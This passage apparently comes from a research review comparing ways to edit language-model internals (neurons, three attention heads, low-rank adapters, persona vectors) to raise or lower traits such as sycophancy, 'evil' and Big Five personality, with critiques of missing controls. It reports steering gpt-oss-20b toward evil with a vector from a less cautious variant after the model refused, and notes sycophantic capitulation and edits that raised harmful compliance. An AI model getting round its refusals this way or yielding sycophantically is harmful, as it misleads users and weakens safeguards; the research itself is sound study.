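| Qwen3.5-2B | 200 from TruthfulQA | 52% | 88% |

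The fall from 36.7% to 0% and the rise from 52% to 88% in the paper's abstract are both results for Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model tested. Qwen3-4B also reached 88%, which makes the two results easy to confuse, but it did so only on the 16 prompts used to find its neurons. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B gained 14 points, compared with 36 for Qwen3.5-2B. The abstract also refers to "the same 10 neurons" right after describing an edit to 20.

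The gains in Qwen3-4B are probably not due to chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the plausible range for the gain is about 9 to 47 points on the 50 new prompts and 4 to 24 points on TruthfulQA. But the gain shrinks from 32 points to 28 and then 14 as the prompts become less similar to those used to choose the neurons.

More corrections don't necessarily mean better judgement, since a model that answered "No" to everything would correct every false claim. All the prompts in the table contain false claims, so it doesn't show whether doubling these neurons also makes the model reject true ones. This would be easy to check, because perturbation probing already uses a true version of each statement to find the neurons.

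A second missing test would measure how often the model gives in, after doubling, when a user objects to a right answer. If the neurons produce second-guessing, it should give in more often than before, and the edit would reduce one kind of sycophancy while worsening the other.

The sycophancy edits also lack a random-neuron control. The refusal experiment had one, and silencing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the logit gap by only 0.2%. That makes it less likely that an arbitrary small edit to these layers would work, but it is weak evidence about doubling sycophancy neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, because it comes from a different trait and a different model, Qwen3-4B. The usable range of strengths is narrow, since multiplying the sycophancy neurons by five made the text less coherent.

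Doubling the sycophancy neurons could also make a model refuse more often, including when a request is harmless. Across nine models, the direction for correcting false statements had an average cosine of 0.37 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, so a push of 1 purely along the first direction moves a model 0.37 along the second on average.

### Changing an internal reading without changing the answer

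An edit can appear to work when measured inside the model but have little effect on its output. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found this when they edited neurons related to the Big Five in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the model to name the trait described by each of the 60 statements in the BFI-2, a standard personality questionnaire. This tests whether the model recognises a trait rather than whether it shows that trait in its own writing.

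For each neuron and trait, the researchers ranked the statements by the neuron's response and scored the ranking by its average precision. Suppose three of ten statements concern extraversion, and they rank first, second and fifth. Among the statements down to each of those ranks, the share that concern extraversion is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. The average precision is the mean of these shares, or about 0.87. If the three statements took the top three places, the neuron would score 1.

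The top 30% of neurons for a trait formed its set. The researchers could boost the set by giving each neuron a value near the highest it reached on that trait's statements, or suppress it by giving each neuron a value near the lowest it reached on the other statements. Like DPN-LE and NPTI, the method does not use output vectors, so the sets are not groups of generators and suppressors.

To read the model's internal state, they trained a linear classifier to name the trait from the residual stream, and edited the layer where it worked best (layer 16). These were the results:

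- Boosting the target trait's neurons moved the classifier towards that trait, with little spillover.
- Suppressing the original trait's neurons mostly scattered the readings over other traits. Only about one reading landed on the target for every four that landed on some other wrong trait.
- Doing both moved up to about 80% of the readings to the target.

One would expect scattering when an edit removes support for one option without adding support for another, as in the earlier example where lowering "wonderful" made both alternatives more likely.

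The model's written labels were harder to change. When the researchers edited only layer 16, almost none changed to the target. They had to edit 30% of the neurons in the whole model, or roughly 138,000, to reach a success rate of about 50% for the best trait. DPN-LE, by comparison, edits some 1,400 neurons. Extraversion was the easiest target. Attempts to produce "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality" often produced "Extraversion" instead, and edits for the other two traits had little effect.

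Harada and Hamada suggest that the rest of the network counteracts or dilutes the edit. This may be true, but the internal result was also much easier to get, because the classifier used the output of the same layer that they edited. Setting thousands of neurons to values typical of extraversion statements moves that output towards its usual state on those statements, so the classifier's result should change almost automatically. Harada and Hamada also chose the neurons and tested the edits on the same 60 statements.

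The study's explanation for the spillover into extraversion is that extraversion neurons overlap more with those of other traits. Another possibility is that a badly disturbed model tends to answer "Extraversion", which would make extraversion both the easiest target and the most common mistake. Editing a random set of neurons of the same size would show how often this happens, but the study doesn't include that control.

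### Three attention heads

Some of the strongest evidence for a small, localised edit concerns attention heads. *Steering at the Source* examines six personas (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist "loser") in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers computed a separate persona vector for the output of each head. An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, so the layer's persona vector is the sum of the heads' vectors $v_i$. A head's share can then be measured with a dot product:

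$$s_i = v_i \cdot \sum_j v_j$$

This is similar to the change in a neuron's contribution between two sets of texts. In each model, the same three heads in one layer scored highest for all six personas. The researchers then steered the heads by adding each head's own persona vector to its output.

To compare places to steer, they asked how strong a trait could get while coherence stayed at 80 or more. They found the best trait score available at each coherence level above that limit and averaged the results. These are the averages for adding humour to Qwen2.5-7B under a neutral prompt:

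| Where the researchers added the vector | Average trait score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward layer | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 |
| Three heads | 60.7 |
| Three heads plus heads that oppose the persona | 41.1 |

Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. Steering the residual stream after attention worked better in the other three Llama comparisons, which involved making the model more evil, more sycophantic or more inclined to invent facts. When the goal on Llama was to remove a trait that the prompt had asked for, steering the three heads worked best for every persona.

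A silencing test supports the heads' importance. The researchers prompted Qwen to show a persona, then zeroed the highest-scoring heads, starting in the key layer and then in two others. Trait scores dropped sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect, which makes this test better controlled than the sycophancy edits. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

But the same heads matter for all six personas, so silencing them wouldn't remove only sycophancy. They seem to carry prompted styles in general through to the answer. A steering edit is specific to humour or sycophancy because of the vector added to the heads, not the choice of heads.

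In the last row of the table, including the opposing heads lowered the score from 60.7 to 41.1. A worse result is expected, because an opposing head's persona vector points away from the overall persona direction, and adding more of it pushes against the trait, as with the invented neuron G. The drop therefore doesn't show that suppressors are poor targets. Testing whether removing opposition helps would require silencing these heads or subtracting their vectors.

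The study also steered the outputs of feed-forward layers, one layer at a time, with very little effect on traits. This is evidence against editing all the neurons in one layer with a single average vector, but it doesn't rule out editing chosen neurons across many layers, as DPN-LE does.

Finding the heads takes little compute because it requires only recorded answers and some arithmetic, without silencing every head in turn. In the larger models gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, several layers contained such heads. The tests used separate questions, so they don't show whether the effect lasts through a conversation.

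### Trained amplifiers and suppressors

Training can produce something close to a pair of opposite edits. A low-rank adapter is a small set of weight changes, trained while the original model stays fixed. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, adapters for two traits change it to

$$W' = W + s_1\,\Delta W_1 + s_2\,\Delta W_2$$

The scales $s_1$ and $s_2$ set the strength of each trait, and a negative scale reverses the change. Adding the adapters to the weights does not increase the compute needed to produce replies.

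Researchers have trained adapters of this kind in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, making an amplifier and a suppressor for each Big Five trait. A larger model wrote pairs of answers, one with the wanted character and one without, and the smaller model learned to prefer the first. The smaller model then trained on text in which it reflected on having that character. This takes much more preparation than perturbation probing, which finds neurons in minutes.

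On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than the other traits, with little loss of ability. Reversing an amplifier suppressed its trait. Steering vectors can't always be reversed this way. Sun and Zhang found that subtracting an altruism vector didn't reliably make a model selfish. The adapters can also be combined, but using too many or making them too strong lowered MMLU scores.

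The adapters have opposite effects because they were trained towards opposite goals. They change weights throughout the model, and nobody has shown whether they work by strengthening generators, weakening suppressors or doing something else. Comparing each neuron's contribution with and without an adapter could show which.

These experiments also included a control, an adapter trained with the instruction to leave all five traits alone. It had almost as large an effect as the agreeableness amplifier on how often the model wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection. Much of the amplifier's effect therefore probably comes from the training procedure itself rather than from increased agreeableness.

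The edits also affected safety. Making the model less agreeable made it comply with more harmful requests, even though the definition of agreeableness included compliance. The definition also included concern for others, which may have mattered more. Combining amplifiers for agreeableness and conscientiousness reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), with few extra refusals of harmless requests.

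The adapters are also among the few edits tested over longer conversations. Researchers tried to lower openness in 15-turn conversations, running 20 for each method. A system prompt worked at first, but its effect faded. An adapter kept openness low throughout, and so did a method that limits activations along a direction during replies. The methods' strengths weren't matched, so the result doesn't show which works best.

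### Where persona vectors fail

A persona vector is the simplest alternative because it needs to be added at only one layer. But it adds little to traits that a model already shows strongly. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models they audited.

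Combining vectors is less reliable. The researchers took 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and added every pair of their vectors at full strength. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed strong, destructive if both scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone, and dominant if one stayed strong while the other weakened. A trait counts as steerable if it starts low and rises when its vector is added.

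| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

When the vectors for two steerable traits were added together, both traits kept their full effect in only 35 of 120 pairs. Zeng and colleagues conclude that interference is worst where the model is easiest to manipulate. But two vectors at full strength also make a larger total push than one, about 1.4 times as large if they have equal length and are at right angles. Some pairs may have failed because this larger push made the text break down, not because the traits conflict. Adding a random vector of the same length to one trait vector would separate the two causes, but the study has no random-vector controls.

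*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports a similar decline in trait strength and text coherence as more traits are added. Averaging vectors scaled to the same length worked best, though the strength might need adjusting with each added trait. Transfer to a new task depended on how naturally the trait fitted that task. Neuron edits may have the same problems, but most experiments on them changed one trait at a time.

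Even strong steering can fail once the model starts to reason. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" examples, Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a version of the model trained to be less cautious. In the original model, this vector raised the average evil score to as much as 62 out of 100. In some replies, however, the model wrote in its reasoning that the answer was becoming harmful, then returned to refusing. A test based only on the first word of a reply would miss this change.

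Searching across five layers and six steering strengths took 9.6 hours per trait on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B. Measuring each trait before steering lets researchers skip the search for those that are already strong, about 40% of the traits in that model.

### Comparing neuron edits with the alternatives

It would be easy to line up the best figure for each method and declare a winner, but the figures measure different things:

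| What changes | Main models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 neurons | Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3-4B | Correcting false claims, keeping a right answer |
| 30% of neurons | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Naming the trait in a statement |
| Three attention heads | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Judge's scores for six personas and for coherence |
| Trained adapters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Judge's scores and questionnaires for the Big Five |
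| A vector at one layer | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | Judge's scores for 53 traits |

On its own benchmark, NPTI scored higher than a steering vector, but an outside team found that it controlled traits less well than fine-tuned weight changes. Nobody seems to have compared neuron edits with the three heads or the trained adapters on the same model and prompts. No published work compares the perturbation-probing edits with any of these alternatives on sycophancy.

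Even methods tested in one study can be hard to compare. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests steering during replies and preventative steering, Anthropic's method of adding the vector during training. Steering during replies brought the trait below 6% in every model, usually with good coherence, while preventative steering suppressed it only partly. But preventative steering had a much harder task. Steering during replies started with ordinary models, which showed the trait 4 to 34% of the time, while preventative steering had to counteract training on data that instils the trait, which pushed it to between 89 and 100% without any steering.

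A fair test of neuron edits could use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which head steering and trained adapters already exist. Researchers would adjust each method until all of them produced equally coherent text, then compare sycophancy on the same new conversations. Those conversations would need to include users who are wrong from the start, users who object to a right answer, and users who are right. If every user were wrong from the start, an edit that made the model disagree with everyone would score best.
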